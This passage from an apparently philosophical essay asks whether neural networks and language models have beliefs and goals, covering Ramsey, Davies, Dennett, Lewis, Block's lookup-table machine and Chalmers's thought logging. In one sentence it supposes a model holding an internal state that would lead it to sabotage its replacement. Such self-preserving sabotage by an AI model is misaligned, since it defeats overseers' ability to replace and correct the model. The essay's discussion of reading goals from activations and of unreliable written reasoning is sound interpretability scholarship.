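Clark also proposed a way to identify the belief behind an action without finding a separate state for it. We ask whether the person would have acted if they had not had the belief. Someone who sees a car crash and calls for an ambulance would not have called if they had not believed there had been a crash, but they would still have called if they had not believed that cats have fur.

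In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich replies with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion using his belief about the train and never thought about the hotel. Without that belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. Such cases are common, because people often have several good reasons for the same conclusion.

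An experimenter can run a better test on an artificial network by removing the state for the train while holding the state for the hotel at its original value, so that the hotel state cannot make up for the loss. If the conclusion disappears, the network had used the belief about the train to reach it. Anthropic's researchers used a similar control when they held parts of the J-space fixed while changing the rest of an activation. The test requires two states that the experimenter can change independently. The made-up network shows that these states need not be in different places, but if nobody can separate them at all, Ramsey and colleagues' problem returns.

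A successful search of this kind would be good evidence that a network has beliefs, even by the demanding standard of Ramsey and colleagues, but a failed one would be much weaker evidence that it has none. They admitted that their own networks might contain a hidden code with a separate state for each proposition, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to find it.

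### No beliefs, or different ones?

Beliefs might exist even if no internal code stores them as separate parts of a system. Ancient astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets they talked about existed. Perhaps people are similarly wrong in thinking that beliefs are separate.

Stich came to think that this problem made the debate impossible to settle. If "belief" refers only to something that fits nearly everything common sense says about beliefs, then a few errors in common sense would mean that beliefs do not exist, and eliminativism would be true but trivial. The philosopher William Lycan held that the word refers to some natural kind that we barely understand, so we could be wrong about most of its properties and still be talking about beliefs. On that view, it is hard to see what could show that beliefs do not exist. Stich had once hoped for a theory of reference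 between these two, but he concluded that there was probably no correct theory for such cases, and so no fact about whether eliminativism is true.

Egan avoids the question by denying that everyday psychology makes any claim about how the brain or a network realises beliefs. If that is right, researchers could study a system's activations to explain how its beliefs work, but they could not conclude that it has no beliefs just because the information it stores is spread across many activations. Someone worried about a particular network can accept this and still want to know whether its goals can act independently, since that affects whether engineers could remove one goal without disturbing the others.

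### Tacit knowledge

Martin Davies proposed a standard for knowledge that does not require a written rule or a separate symbol. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) places this standard between two extremes. One extreme is explicit knowledge, which a program has if it looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. The other is mere conformity to a rule, which requires only that a system's answers match the rule, whatever produces them. This requirement is easy to meet. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform to a rule about pointed and floppy ears, and equally to one about slit and round pupils.

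Tacit knowledge lies in between. The system does not store the rule as a statement, but the rule describes a real structure inside it that causes its answers. Davies set three conditions:

- Its inputs and outputs have meanings.
- Inputs that share a meaning also share some physical property to which the system responds.
- The same mechanism produces all the answers that the rule covers.

Suppose a system answers a hundred questions about Paris correctly. It may have tacit knowledge if one mechanism contributes to all the answers, but it only conforms to the facts about Paris if a hundred unrelated mechanisms produce them.

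Davies thought that connectionist networks would not meet his conditions. Network A's inputs share parts, since every proposition about dogs begins with the same eight digits, but this does not show that a single mechanism inside the network processes those propositions. Budding argues that the transformer architecture can meet all three conditions, and that there is preliminary evidence that some transformers do. Every occurrence of a token such as "Paris" starts from the same vector, which provides the shared physical property. For the shared mechanism, Budding relies on fact-editing experiments, such as those that changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city.

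A single edit that changes many related answers is evidence of a common mechanism. But such edits often fail when the question is reversed, so the model may have tacit knowledge of a narrower rule than "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", perhaps one about how to continue text that mentions the tower. Davies's standard therefore gives researchers something definite to look for in the activations, namely a common mechanism. Finding one would show that a rule guides the model's answers, but not whether the model believes the rule or has it as a goal.

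### Judging by what a system does

Interpretationists think we should identify beliefs and goals from a system's behaviour rather than by searching for inner causes. In 1973, Donald Davidson described an interpreter who knows nothing about a speaker's beliefs, desires or language and has to work them all out together from behaviour. The interpreter assumes the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, because otherwise almost any interpretation would fit. Daniel Dennett later argued that we take the "intentional stance" towards a system when we predict its behaviour by asking what it ought to do given its beliefs and goals. People do this with a chess program when they expect it to protect its queen. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and goals in the only sense that matters.

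This view is immune to Ramsey and colleagues' argument, as Stich acknowledges. If having beliefs depends only on behaving appropriately, nothing inside a network could show that it has none. Alice's case is harder for the view. Both of her desires explain why she went to the office, and if nothing she does or would do distinguishes them, an interpretationist has to say there is no fact about which one caused her to go.

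Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply a related approach to language models in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from ordinary observations, such as that a model answered a question or made a suggestion, and infer other mental states from them. Answering a question suggests knowing the answer, and knowing something involves believing it. They conclude that advanced language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They treat behaviour as evidence for these states and do not define the states by it, so they could accept that an unusual inner mechanism might count against a model having them. A critic can object to the first step, because whether a model really "answered" or only produced suitable text is part of the dispute.

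An interpretationist can still search a system's activations to predict what it would do in untested situations. If researchers find a state that would make a model sabotage its replacement in the right circumstances, that is evidence about the model's goals. But on this view, the search could not overrule a complete account of what the system does and would do. A state labelled "sabotage" that never affected anything would not be a goal, even if a probe could read it clearly.

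### Lewis and the facts about Karl

David Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974 with a different version of the task, which is to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from everything about him as a physical system. The interpreter may use facts about Karl's brain as well as his behaviour, so two people who behave alike need not have the same beliefs.

Lewis did not regard this as a practical task, because nobody knows all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers points out that we come much closer to knowing all the physical facts about an AI system.

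People can have all the facts about a network and still disagree about how to interpret them. Even with all 73 numbers in Network A in front of them, Egan would still disagree with Ramsey and colleagues about whether any of its stored propositions can have an effect on its own. On Lewis's view, a search of the activations supplies part of the evidence, and can decide between interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well. But it can't replace the principles that connect inner states with beliefs and desires, or show which of those principles are right.

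### A conversation from a giant table

These views lead to very different conclusions about a machine that Ned Block described in 1981. It stores every possible conversation up to a certain length, with a sensible reply at each point. When a user types something, the machine finds the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It could pass for an intelligent person, but it only searches a list. Block meant it as a counterexample to the idea that intelligent conversation is enough for intelligence.

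Nobody could build a lookup table with a response to every possible input, because there are too many inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible sequences of only 100 tokens, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Millière and Buckner add that language models do not work like such a table. They memorise some text, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they produce text that is not in their training data.

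The table has many separate parts, but none of them is a belief by Ramsey and colleagues' standard. Each entry belongs to a whole conversation. If the machine places the Eiffel Tower in Paris in a billion conversations, it does so through a billion entries, and changing one to "Rome" affects only that conversation. The machine also has no tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, because its answers about Paris conform to the facts but have no common cause.

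A strict interpretationist has to say that the machine has beliefs. One can reply that the example is irrelevant because the machine is impossible, and any system small enough to exist would need a cleverer way of producing its answers. This is a good reason to treat intelligent behaviour as evidence of something more than a table. But the reply also makes the inner workings matter, since it implies that the behaviour impresses us partly because of what must produce it. Lewis's interpreter can look inside the machine and take the table into account. If we think the machine has no beliefs, that is a reason to prefer a view that lets the interpreter consider how the machine works.

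The example also shows that searching a system's internal states could reveal that it works from a table, which no conversation with it could do. That finding alone would not show that a table is the wrong sort of thing to have beliefs.

### Keeping a log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers tries to make progress without first settling what has a mind. His generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, include states whose contents are not like sentences, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings. They require neither a language of thought nor a network designed around beliefs and desires. He suspects that "belief" could mean several things, and that some disputes about which systems have beliefs are partly about what the word means.

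He expects any system with such attitudes to act, at least roughly, in ways that fit its goals and beliefs, even if its psychology is otherwise very unlike ours. Whether Block's machine has generalised attitudes depends on how we define them. A thermostat has one state that varies with the temperature and controls the heating. The machine's lookup table has no comparable state for the location of the Eiffel Tower.

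With this broad notion in place, Chalmers proposes thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log might contain these entries:

| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Win this game |
| Judgement, with a credence of 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | Move the queen to f8 |
| Action | Move the queen to f8 |

Lewis had already suggested a format for entries about Karl, in which each entry lists the attitude, its strength, the time and a sentence expressing its content. Chalmers would allow attitudes other than belief and desire, and new notation for contents that no sentence captures well. Some logs might also record the mechanism behind each attitude, or the system's reasons for it.

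Chalmers expects the project to take decades. One obstacle is that no complete theory yet explains which internal states amount to which attitudes. Even in principle, a log might not capture all of a system's attitudes, because some could depend on whether a program eventually stops running, and no general procedure can determine this for every program.

Each current method supplies only part of a log. Sparse autoencoders don't show how features combine into propositions, and probes test only for propositions chosen in advance. A model's written reasoning looks most like a finished log because it is already in sentences and sometimes includes goals, but it is often inaccurate and leaves a lot out. We might train a model that does not reason in writing to report its states correctly, but we would need the log we were trying to make in order to check its reports. With language models, it is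 also unclear how many entries should be about words and how many about the world.

If a search of the activations overcame these obstacles, it could produce a log good enough to predict what a system will do, even if it didn't show whether the system has a mind. Recording the system's reasons would be harder. The entry "Clouseau thinks the butler is lying" could be correct whether he concluded this from his belief about the train, his belief about the hotel or both, but an entry giving his reason would have to identify which. If a network's beliefs overlap so much that no experiment could separate their effects, there may be no correct reason to record.
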